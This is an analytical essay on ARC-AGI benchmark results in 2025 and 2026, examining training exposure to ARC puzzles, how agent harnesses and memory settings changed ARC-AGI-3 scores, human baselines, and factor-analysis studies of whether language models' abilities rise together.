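In December 2025, while these scores were climbing, ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that models were overfitting on knowledge. In *knowledge-dependent overfitting*, a model does well even on hidden test items because it has trained on so much similar material. Hidden items therefore don't reveal the problem, as they do in ordinary overfitting, where a model memorises its training items and fails on new ones.

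The published evidence is an excerpt from Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning during ARC Prize's testing. ARC Prize gave the model the grids as numbers, with instructions that mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." In ARC's usual display, 3 is green and 6 is magenta.

This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because a model that assigned two of ARC's ten colours to those numbers at random would get both right one time in 90, and it would first have to think of using colours at all. The real model was not borrowing a common convention either. In the standard colour code for computer terminals, 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan.

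So Gemini had almost certainly learned about ARC in training. This may have been unintended, since a model trained on the web would encounter the public puzzles and their solutions. But developers also had a reason to train for the test deliberately, because by the end of 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were all reporting ARC scores when they released models.

Chollet and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the exposure was accidental or intentional. They believe it helps models solve ARC puzzles, but they cannot say how much.

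### How a hidden set can fail

Keeping puzzles secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still learn what the secret puzzles are like, especially if the published ones are similar. ARC-AGI-2's designers wanted scores on one evaluation set to predict scores on the others, so they sorted the puzzles to keep people's average success on the public, semi-private and private evaluation sets within one percentage point. This makes scores easier to compare, but similarity between the sets also makes it easier to prepare for the hidden one.

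ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could exploit the similarity. A model generates new puzzles in the style of the public ones and tries to solve them. A program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The improved model then repeats the process, which can run to millions of puzzles without human help because the checking is automatic.

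A rough calculation shows why such numbers matter. If every ARC rule consisted of three steps, each drawn from 50 basic operations, there would be 50³ = 125,000 possible rules. A million random training puzzles would cover each rule eight times on average, so a hidden puzzle would be new only in its details. With four steps there would be 6.25 million rules, and a million puzzles could cover at most 16 percent of them. Real puzzles do not come from a fixed list of operations, so the calculation is only illustrative. But it suggests that ARC-AGI-2's longer combinations should have protected it for a while, and that a developer could overcome this protection with more synthetic puzzles.

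*ARC-AGI-3* argues that enough of this training could remove the need for a model to adapt during the test. Gemini still needed to adapt in early 2026. If it had already known nearly every kind of rule, long reasoning should have made little difference, yet Deep Think scored far higher than Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini may no longer have needed to adapt on some easier puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro solved one from ARC-AGI-1 with 96 tokens of reasoning, where Deep Think used 138,000. Gemini 3 Pro probably recognised the rule almost at once, either because it was familiar or because it was very easy.

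Leaked answers are a less likely explanation for the high scores because the best 2026 contest entry also scored above 90 percent on the private puzzles, which have stayed offline.

### How many points exposure was worth

Gemini's knowledge of the colour code proves that it had been exposed to the puzzle format, but is very weak evidence about how that exposure affected its score. In the human studies, practice on sample items helped people, but familiarisation with a test's format hardly did. Knowing that 3 means green is familiarisation, and the fragment of Gemini's reasoning is no evidence that it had also practised, for example by solving a million synthetic puzzles.

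One way to measure the effect would be to test models on altered formats. Replacing ARC's digits with symbols lowered GPT-5.2's ARC-AGI-2 score by about a third, though symbols may simply be harder to read. The drop could also underestimate the full benefit of exposure, because a model that has learned which rules ARC's designers like to use can still apply that knowledge when the digits are gone.

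New puzzles of a different kind would test for knowledge of the ARC format. Suppose designers who had never worked on ARC wrote a new set, and people solved 60 percent of both the old and the new puzzles. If a model scored 95 percent on the old set and 75 percent on the new one, familiarity with ARC might explain some or all of the 20-point gap. The new puzzles could also be harder for machines in ways that people do not notice. Testing a second model, known to have had no ARC training, would help to check this. If it scored 5 points lower on the new set than on the old, familiarity could explain about 15 of the first model's 20 points.

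Nobody seems to have run that comparison. Beger and colleagues came close with 50 new puzzles, but these were harder than the old ones. ARC-AGI-3's games are a much bigger change. In March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40 percent on them and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50 percent, although both had done well on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's researchers think such results support their view that these models' reasoning depends on knowledge of the domain.

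The collapse shows that skill at static puzzles was not enough for the games. It cannot show how many ARC-AGI-2 points came from exposure, because the games also require players to explore and discover the goal for themselves. A score near zero also does not always mean that the model understood nothing, because a model that finishes a level in ten times as many moves as the human baseline gets only 1 percent for that level.

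The most direct test would be to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training data includes ARC puzzles or imitations of them, and compare their scores. This would be expensive for a large model, and finding every imitation in the training data would be hard. No laboratory is known to have published such a comparison.

Adding ARC material to a model's training data is easier than removing it. When Nguyen and Trinh trained Qwen3.8-27B on its own successful reasoning about ARC puzzles, its score rose by only a few points. The gain may have been small because the model had already been trained on such puzzles. The loop that *ARC-AGI-3* describes would also use perhaps a thousand times as many examples.

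Nearly all the models ARC Prize tested in 2026 presumably learned from the web, where ARC's public puzzles are easy to find. Yet in October alone, the scores it listed ranged from 1.9 percent for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL to 91.3 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Casual exposure to the puzzles is therefore not enough for a high score. The leading models must have had something else, which could be stronger general reasoning or far more systematic practice.

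The models' lead over people could have a similar pair of explanations. The essay on the human baseline suggested that people score so low partly because some puzzles have several reasonable answers, and noted that ARC Prize had deliberately built in some ambiguity. If so, a solver who reasons perfectly but knows nothing about ARC would still lose points by choosing answers the designers didn't intend. GPT-6.2's score of 95.8 percent means either that ambiguous puzzles are rare or that the model has learned what ARC's designers usually intend. Comparing able people's wrong answers with the models' right answers to the same puzzles might show which explanation is correct.

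### Whether learning the domain counts as generalisation

Even if models had trained on millions of synthetic puzzles, their defenders could object to the word "overfitting", because the models solve new puzzles. Students of physics or chess also learn from examples and then solve unseen problems, and this is not considered cheating. ARC Prize's researchers partly agree. They describe the change that made such learning possible as genuine progress, and credit reasoning models with some fluid intelligence.

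They nevertheless contrast the models with people, whose reasoning they say "is *not* bound by domain knowledge". That contrast looks too sharp given the history of Raven's matrices, on which scores probably rose partly because people had learned the habit of looking for abstract relations. The people who tried ARC-AGI-2 in San Diego had grown up with the same habit, so their reasoning may also depend on what they have learned.

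But people acquired those habits from activities unrelated to the test, so the habits are likely to help with other unfamiliar problems too. A model that has practised on imitation ARC puzzles may have learned something equally broad, or only how ARC puzzles work, and its score would be the same either way. Success on unseen puzzles from the same designers is evidence that the model generalises within ARC, but it doesn't show how far the ability reaches beyond ARC.

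Chollet's definition of intelligence is a further difficulty for the defence, because it takes into account how much practice a system needed to reach its score. The companies have not said how much practice went into the rise from 3 to 96 percent, so under this definition the rise is a large gain in skill but an unknown gain in intelligence. The difference does not matter to a user who only wants the puzzles solved, but it does matter to anyone who expects the model to handle problems for which no one has generated large numbers of practice examples.

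## ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, replacing static grid puzzles with short video games that come without instructions. No leading model scored above 0.5 percent at launch. In September, one model scored 62.7 percent when it played through one piece of software and 99.9 percent through another.

### Games without instructions

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, which changes only when the player acts. The player has up to five keys, an undo button and the option of clicking on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. An AI model receives the grid as text, with a short prompt telling it that it is playing a game and should try to win.

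In an invented game of this kind, the screen shows a white square, grey walls and a blue box. The player discovers that four keys move the square and that entering the box does nothing. Touching a blue patch turns the square blue, and entering the box then ends the level. The next level has patches of two colours. A player who has understood that the square must match the box needs only a few moves, while one who finished the first level by luck has to explore again.

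The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* divides the skill these games require into exploring, building a model of how the game works, setting a goal and planning. The static puzzles had mainly tested the second of these. Players need much the same basic knowledge as for the static puzzles, plus simple physics such as gravity and bouncing. The designers banned letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go". Every game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels require players to combine what they have learned.

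ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones. ARC-AGI-2's evaluation sets were closely matched, but ARC-AGI-3's hidden games are designed to be harder than the public ones and to have different mechanics, so practising on the public games should help less. Public scores are also a poor guide to performance on the hidden games, and ARC Prize released a program that scores 100 percent on the public set by replaying human moves.

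### What 100 percent means

ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco to find games that people could solve. Participants had the same session length and about the same pay as in the ARC-AGI-2 study, including $5 for each game they finished. They had one attempt at each game, with a limit of 20 to 30 minutes. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it completed every level, which was a stricter version of ARC-AGI-2's two-person rule.

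The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the middle one as the human baseline. With an even number of people, it takes the slower of the two in the middle. According to ARC Prize's documentation, the score for a completed level is then

level score = (human baseline ÷ actions taken)², up to a maximum of 1.15

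If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores (10 / 20)², or 25 percent. A model that takes 8 would score 156 percent, but the score is capped at 115 percent. Thinking, running code and other steps that leave the game unchanged do not count as actions.

Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21. A model that matches the baseline on the first level and then gets stuck scores 1 / 21, or about 5 percent. If it needed five times as many actions as the baseline, roughly the point at which ARC Prize ends the run, it would score 0.04 / 21, or 0.2 percent. A model could therefore finish the first level of every game and still score well below 1 percent.

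*Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reported scores of 100 percent for people and 0.26 percent for leading AI. momom2, a commenter on an online forum, called this "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its measures to produce the result. momom2 is right about the human figure, which is 100 percent by definition. The human baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level, so it describes a typical successful player.

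Typical participants did much worse. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, and participants completed every level in 145 of them (42 percent). All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public set. The average on the harder hidden games is probably lower.

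momom2 also objected that the scoring comes close to a binary measure of whether a system matches the best people. The baseline is the median successful player rather than the best one, and later models have scored at many levels between 0 and 100 percent. Squaring does make inefficient play look worse than it is, however, since a model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline loses three quarters of the credit.

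### Scores in 2026

A small neural network with no language ability won a preview contest in 2025, scoring 12.58 percent on three hidden games. It learned to predict which actions would change the screen and then tried those. The language models that ARC Prize tested on the full benchmark in March 2026 did far worse, scoring below half a percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two newer models scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent on the semi-private games.

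Scores then rose quickly. The Standard harness in the table is ARC Prize's own minimal software, while the Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's developer offers.

| Date | System | Harness | Test set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | Semi-private | 30.2% |
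| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 100% |
| December | Tufa Labs' contest entry | Its own | Private | 72.56% |

The last row shows the winner of the ARC-AGI-3 contest, as Faisal reports. The winner could not use a commercial model, so its score is not directly comparable with those above it.

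When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, many news stories compared its score of 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses, and admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent, which is still an eightfold increase in two months.

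ARC Prize's list of results up to 20 November also gives ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.09 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. The list gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and does not name the harness. Its figure for GPT-6 is the Provider Adapter score, so the others may be too. Three models scored between 90 and 93 percent on ARC-AGI-2, but their listed ARC-AGI-3 scores are 7.78 percent for GPT-5.6, 30.16 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 97.46 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. Without knowing the harness, one cannot tell how much of that spread reflects the models.

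### What the model remembers between moves

After each move, the Standard harness discards the private reasoning that led to it. The model still has access to past moves and its own replies, so it can use earlier reasoning only if it wrote that reasoning in a reply.

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July was surprising for a system that had proved a longstanding conjecture in mathematics, and OpenAI examined its games afterwards. The model was losing its reasoning. It was also losing its earlier moves, because the harness dropped the oldest messages whenever the record passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 42 screens at most. The sixth level of one public game takes around 50 actions, so the start of a level could drop out of the record before the model finished it.

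OpenAI then changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move. The other, called *compaction*, summarized the older part of a long record instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. According to OpenAI, the model thought less before each move because it no longer had to work out the game from scratch, and it followed more coherent strategies.

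OpenAI made the two changes one after the other and saw an improvement from each, but its published scores don't separate their effects. It also ran the experiment on the easier public games. If the score on the semi-private games had risen in the same proportion, it would have gone from 7.8 to about 22 percent, still below the 30.2 percent that Claude Opus 5 had scored with the Standard harness. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's new score beat Opus 5's, but the two scores came from different sets of games.

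Chollet welcomed OpenAI's findings. He acknowledged that using different settings for different developers could make comparisons less fair, but considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize later published both scores for GPT-6 Astra. According to its leaderboard, the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations, much as OpenAI said its July settings did.

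### How GPT-6 Astra played

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and total costs on the semi-private games at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

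Running Astra at higher effort lowered the cost of the whole test, whereas the o3 preview's extra attempts had multiplied its cost. Every move in a game requires another call to the model, and Astra needed fewer moves at higher effort. With the Standard harness, going from medium to maximum effort reduced the cost by 46 percent. Even the cheapest run in the table cost about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $15 to $25 for each game they tried.

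Reasoning effort strongly affected the score with the Standard harness but barely affected it with the adapter. This fits OpenAI's explanation for the July results, since a model that has to rediscover the rules at every move benefits more from extra thinking. TNW reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. That run should have produced little private reasoning to preserve, so the adapter's other features, such as its summaries, may account for more of the gain than the first feature's name suggests. Alternatively, the model may have reasoned in its visible replies.

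Astra built what ARC Prize calls compact symbolic world models of unfamiliar games. It wrote the mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves. In the made-up game above, such a model might record that the square takes the colour of any patch it touches and that the level ends when the square and the box match. A player with those two rules can plan a route without further experiments.

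Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. If that figure covers all the levels, it must come from the adapter runs, because beating the baseline on so many levels would produce a score well above 62.7 percent.

It is strong evidence that Astra wasted few moves, but weaker evidence that it learned with less effort than people, because a model can try out any number of plans in its reasoning without using an action. People had a time limit and earned $5 for finishing a game however many moves they took, so they had no financial reason to save moves. Models may have had no reason to save them either, since OpenAI says that models are not told how they will be scored.

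### Software that supplies a method

Some developers went much further than restoring memory. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) presents Schema, a harness that has models play "like physicists". The model first decides which parts of the screen are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and uses the program to plan. When a prediction fails, the model revises the program.

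Schema scored 98.98 percent on the public games with two Claude models and 95.35 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol, without changing any model's weights. These are the developers' own figures. For GPT-5.6 Sol, there are now three scores on the same 25 games:

- 13.3 percent with the Standard harness
- 38.3 percent with retained reasoning and compaction
- 95.35 percent with Schema

Restoring the model's memory added 25 points, and Schema scored another 57 points above that. Some of those 57 points come from reruns rather than the method of play. Whenever Schema scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues ran it again with a stronger model or at higher effort and kept the better result, whereas people had only one attempt. If a system had an 80 percent chance of playing a game perfectly and otherwise scored zero, a second run after each failure would raise its average from 80 to 96 percent.

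TNW reports that NVIDIA also built a harness and that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with it. The games were presumably the public ones. TNW compares this result with the model's score of 30.2 percent, but that score came from the semi-private set, and a level earns full marks only if the model clears it in no more actions than the baseline. TNW gives no details of NVIDIA's method.

Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, reached 99.95 percent on the 25 public games with the same model. It kept the history in an external log, and the model retrieved what it needed from that log. The model also wrote 734 scripts, and the software around it checked and carried out its plans.

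In Bedi (2026), an agent running GPT-5.6 won all 183 public levels and wrote manuals. The weaker Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42 percent by learning from them. This shows that Gemini could follow the manuals, but not that it could have discovered the rules by itself.

Memory and tools do not help every model this much. In May, ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, an agent harness that has memory and can run code, and tested it on the public games. It scored 5.2 percent, according to ARC Prize's community leaderboard.

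A high score also doesn't show which part of a harness produced it. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models...?*, acknowledges this problem with an earlier agent that wrote games as programs, simplified the programs and checked that they exactly reproduced past observations. To separate the effects of these features, Rodionov built four versions to compare, ranging from a plain agent that takes notes in words to one with all the features.

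### How much help is fair

The comparison with people supports letting models keep their earlier reasoning. People remembered what they had thought a minute earlier, but the Standard harness didn't let models do the same. ARC Prize says that people and AI systems received identical information, which is true of the instructions but not of this memory. Participants also played several games in a session, so they could learn from one game what to expect in the next, while a model's notes last only for the current game. OpenAI adds that it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and that its products let them keep it.

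ARC Prize also has reasons for its minimal harness. Every model gets the same software, and ARC Prize believes a general intelligence should not need special handling to cope with a new task. A model can also write anything in its notes, and Astra scored 62.7 percent that way. On this view, note-taking is part of adapting to the situation, just as a person who forgot everything after each move but had a notebook would eventually learn to take good notes. But the games are supposed to measure how quickly a player learns their rules, and a model can be good at that but poor at deciding what to write down.

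The Provider Adapter adds no advice about how to play, so restoring memory looks more like removing a handicap than adding an ability. However, outsiders cannot inspect the preserved reasoning, and ARC Prize acknowledged in its technical paper that a model may be using tools behind a company's interface that testers cannot see.

Schema is different because its designers worked out how to approach the games. They recognised that a program could model such games and be tested against the record, and told the model to work that way. In Loesche's experiment with Raven's matrices, people who learned the rules in advance solved more items, but the test no longer measured their ability to find rules. Schema's advice is more general, because the model must still discover each game's rules. But it does part of what ARC-AGI-3 was meant to test, which includes working out how to approach an unfamiliar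 environment.

The method also suits these games unusually well because they are turn-based and nothing changes while the player thinks, so a program can be checked move by move. Few unfamiliar situations outside games allow this.

| Software | What it adds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | The model's own notes | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7%, semi-private |
| Provider Adapter | Preserved reasoning and summaries | GPT-6 Astra: 99.9%, semi-private |
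| Strands Agents | A searchable log, code and checks on plans | Claude Opus 5: 99.95%, public |
| Schema | A method of play and second runs | GPT-5.6 Sol: 95.35%, public |
| Bedi's manuals | Another model's knowledge of the games | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 96.42%, public |

Software lower in the table gives the model more help. OpenAI's July settings belong with the Provider Adapter. NVIDIA's harness belongs with Strands Agents if it only gives the model general tools, and with Schema if it also tells the model how to use them.

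Judging by its June entry, which won an earlier prize in the contest, Tufa Labs falls somewhere between the adapter and Schema. ARC Prize describes a small open model that played by writing and running Python code. It could view the screen as an image or as text, and zoom in on parts of it. The harness deleted the oldest messages, keeping only the instructions and recent history. The team found that the model did better when left to improvise than when given specially designed tools.

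ARC Prize argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that harnesses engineered for familiar games do not generalise to unseen ones. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest of the public set. The paper cites a harness from Duke University that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another.

The example does not support that conclusion well. Neither game was among the three for which the researchers had built their harnesses, so the 97.1 percent score was itself a success on an unseen game. The other game was also one of the hardest for people. Only 2 of 14 finished it, compared with 6 of 12 for the first. The Duke harness evidently helped with some new games, but not all.

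A method supplied by a harness can later become part of a model. ARC Prize expects this to happen with the best ideas. It cites step-by-step reasoning, which outside researchers introduced as a prompting method before OpenAI built it into o1. In July, Schema prescribed building an explicit model of each game, and by September Astra was building something similar without being told to. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra learned this from training on games or from more general training.

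### Practice on similar games

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper warns that a developer can also supply the method by training a model on many machine-made imitations of the games. As with the static puzzles, a computer can check whether the model has succeeded. Such a model could learn to try every key at the start, treat the first level as a tutorial and look for objects that match. The official leaderboard is meant for systems without special preparation, but ARC Prize cannot inspect a company's training data.

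Companies have said little about it. Claude Opus 5 nearly quadrupled the record in July, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that it completed five public games that no model had beaten before. The Decoder noted that Anthropic had not explained the gain, and suggested targeted data labelling and reinforcement learning as plausible causes. OpenAI's account of its July experiment explains how its models learn to use their memory, but not whether they had been trained on games like ARC's.

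The harness cannot explain the rise from 0.5 to 62.7 percent, because ARC Prize produced all of those scores with its own software. The models had improved through better general reasoning, practice on games, or both. Many of the participants in San Francisco had presumably played video games, so they had relevant practice too, but as far as anyone knows they had not spent months on imitations of this test.

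OpenAI offers some evidence of wider ability at games. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that scored 7.8 percent, had won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a commercial game released after the model's training data ended. It used different software there, which supports OpenAI's view that the Standard harness lowered its score. But its training data may have covered the first game in the series, and commercial games give players much more explanation than ARC's do.

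A model that had trained on the public games would probably score higher on them than on hidden ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the hidden ones, but ARC Prize deliberately made the public games easier. Comparing this gap with the gap in people's success on the same two sets would help show whether it comes from training or difficulty, but ARC Prize has released detailed human results only for the public games.

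## Whether abstraction scores rise together with other abilities

If better general reasoning is raising ARC scores, models that score higher on ARC should also be better at other things. Cronbach and Meehl would have called this pattern convergent evidence. Hundreds of language models now have scores on many of the same tests, so researchers can look for the pattern much as Spearman did with schoolchildren's marks.

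### Models as test-takers

The method starts from a table in which each row is a language model and each column is a benchmark, such as a set of science questions or programming tasks. Researchers calculate how strongly each pair of columns correlates. They then use *factor analysis* to find a few underlying factors that could produce those correlations. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes the basic model as

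x = Lf + e

Here x is one model's list of scores and f is its level on each factor. L contains each test's loadings on the factors, and e is the part of the scores that the factors don't explain.

A separate maths factor should appear only if maths benchmarks correlate more with one another than with other tests, such as a geography quiz. If all the tests correlate about equally with one another, the table supports only a general factor, which could be reasoning, knowledge or skill at taking benchmarks.

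Some researchers use principal component analysis instead. It finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, but it doesn't separate variation the tests share from variation specific to each test.

### A dominant first factor

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) examined whether scores on 27 tasks rose together across 29 language models. They found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, but the three-factor solution fitted the data poorly by the usual standards of social science.

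Ilić and Gignac (2024) used far more data in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and kept 591 after removing redundant ones. Scores on the 12 tests had an average correlation of .73, and a general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation. They could not get an acceptable fit with separate factors for fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge and other abilities that psychologists distinguish in people. They concluded that the scores were better described as achievement than as intelligence.

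Also in 2024, Ruan and colleagues used the principal components of such a table to predict how well models would do on other tasks, including some where they act as agents.

The models in these studies are now obsolete, but newer models show a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) used scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) collected published results for models released between 2019 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used its own database.

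| Study | Test-takers | Tests | Variation due to the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | – | up to 39 | about half |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% of shared variation |

In people, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in scores, according to Krakauer. The figures in the table are not strictly comparable, because Zhu's excludes variation peculiar to single tests and Krakauer's includes it. Missing scores also shrink the samples. Only 19 of Krakauer's 39 models had scores on all five main tests, and only 96 of Zhu's 421 configurations, each a model at one level of reasoning effort, had scores on all 12.

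These studies provide little evidence about abstract reasoning tests. Zhu's battery covers academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents, instruction following and paid work, but no ARC-style puzzles. Krakauer's data include a test called ARC, but this is almost certainly the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, an unrelated set of school science questions. In Epoch's analysis, twelve tests accounted for 80 percent of the first component's weight, and neither ARC-AGI-1 nor ARC-AGI-2 was among them.

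Epoch AI includes both in its index of general capability, which combines 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. But including a test in an index does not show that it measures the same thing as the other tests. Epoch AI found a median correlation of .73 between pairs of benchmarks, and correlations between single benchmarks and the index ranged from .46 to .96.

### ARC scores and the shapes of molecules

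The most direct comparison comes from chemistry. A molecule takes different shapes as its bonds rotate, and some shapes are more stable than others. *Human Language Shapes the Emerging Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Semakin, Losev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 28 models could rank 30 shapes of each of 27 molecules by stability, given the coordinates of every atom. Models from 2024 and early 2025 mostly did no better than chance, while the best models of 2026 ranked the shapes almost as well as a general-purpose program for calculating molecular energies.

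Across 15 models, ARC-AGI-2 scores accounted for 83 percent of the variation in ranking accuracy on a chemistry task. Scores on GPQA Diamond accounted for 55 percent, even though it tests graduate-level science. This result would be unlikely if ARC practice had improved only the models' skill with coloured grids.

Another explanation, from Semakin and colleagues, is that newer models are better at nearly everything, so their scores on any two tests will correlate even if the tests have no special connection. The cost of using the models accounted for 82 percent of the variation, almost as much as the 83 percent for ARC-AGI-2. With 15 models, the 95 percent interval around the ARC-AGI-2 figure runs from about 56 to 94 percent, and even that assumes the models are independent, which models from the same company are not.

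The study also found that models had learned a shortcut, which was to count hydrogen bonds, a type of attraction between parts of the molecule. Shapes with more of these bonds are usually more stable. On the 90 pairs in which the shape with more hydrogen bonds was less stable, GPT-6 Astra scored −0.72, where −1 means getting every pair backwards. This shortcut does not explain the correlation with ARC-AGI-2, which comes from pairs with equal numbers of hydrogen bonds.

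### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same table of scores, with one factor dominating in both. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated, so developers who raise it improve performance on all those tasks. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them.

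For example, suppose that practice at puzzles never helps with coding, or vice versa. Also suppose that two companies each release a model every year, and that each year they spend more on both skills.

| Model | Year | Puzzles (%) | Coding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 1 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 2 | 50 | 60 |
| D | 2 | 60 | 50 |
| E | 3 | 80 | 90 |
| F | 3 | 90 | 80 |

Across the six models, the two scores correlate at .92, but subtracting each year's average changes the correlation to −1, because every model is then five points above average on one test and five below on the other. With two tests, the first component's share of the variance in the original scores is (1 + 0.92) / 2, or 96 percent. That share can look like overwhelming evidence of a general ability even though the correlation is negative after the yearly averages are removed.

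Suppose the company behind model C now trains it on synthetic puzzles, raising its puzzle score from 50 to 65. A line fitted through the six models has a slope of 0.92, which predicts a coding gain of about 14 points, but in this example the coding score does not improve. A factor that describes differences between models does not necessarily describe what happens when developers change one of them.

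Among people, too, scores on arithmetic and on the Similarities subtest correlate within a generation, but Similarities scores rose far more from one generation to the next.

Real models differ somewhat from the invented ones. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from each test's scores, the first component's share of the variation fell only from 90 to 77 percent. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for release date lowered the factor's share from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, but the 95 percent interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, which is consistent with either no drop or a very large one.

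Models that beat the trend for their date on one of Krakauer's tests thus tend to beat it on the others. A deep ability would explain this, but so would differences in funding, since at any given date some companies can afford more computation, data and training aimed at benchmarks. Zhu also points out that some of the improvement in newer models is real, so adjusting for date removes some of the ability too.

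Epoch AI's second component separates models that are good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and maths from models with the opposite profile. Anthropic's Claude models fill the first group, hence the "Claudiness" in the title. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models had not become exceptional at advanced maths as a by-product. The component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI treats it as weak evidence that abilities rise together because developers work on each of them.

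Experiments on a single model avoid the problem because only the training changes. In one of the few such experiments, Nguyen and Trinh trained a model on 36,000 synthetic puzzles. It improved on puzzles of the same kind but not on real ARC puzzles. This shows little transfer, though the model was small and the set of puzzles was narrow.

### Systems that are missing from the tables

Small networks trained only on ARC puzzles are the clearest case of abstraction scores without other abilities. The factor studies do not include them, because Zhu and Epoch AI both required a model to have scores on at least eight tests, and a network that can output only coloured grids cannot take a science exam.

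Leaving such systems out raises the correlations. Adding one network that solves 45 percent of the puzzles but cannot code lowers the correlation in the invented table from .92 to .80. The general factor therefore partly reflects what companies choose to build. Nobody sells a language model that can only do puzzles, so the models on sale that are good at puzzles are good at other things too.

People can expect a leading company's newest model to be good at most things besides ARC, even if they don't know that its ARC score is high.

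### A proof at 7.8 percent

GPT-5.6 Sol is the opposite case, with a poor abstraction score but a great achievement elsewhere. In July 2026, it proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which concerns graphs (networks of points joined by lines) and had been open for about 50 years. OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* shows that if a finite graph has no line whose removal would cut off one part from another, some collection of loops runs along every line exactly twice. On a cube, the loops around the six faces do this because each edge borders two faces. Loops around faces also work for any such graph that can be drawn flat without crossings, but the conjecture includes graphs that can't be drawn that way.

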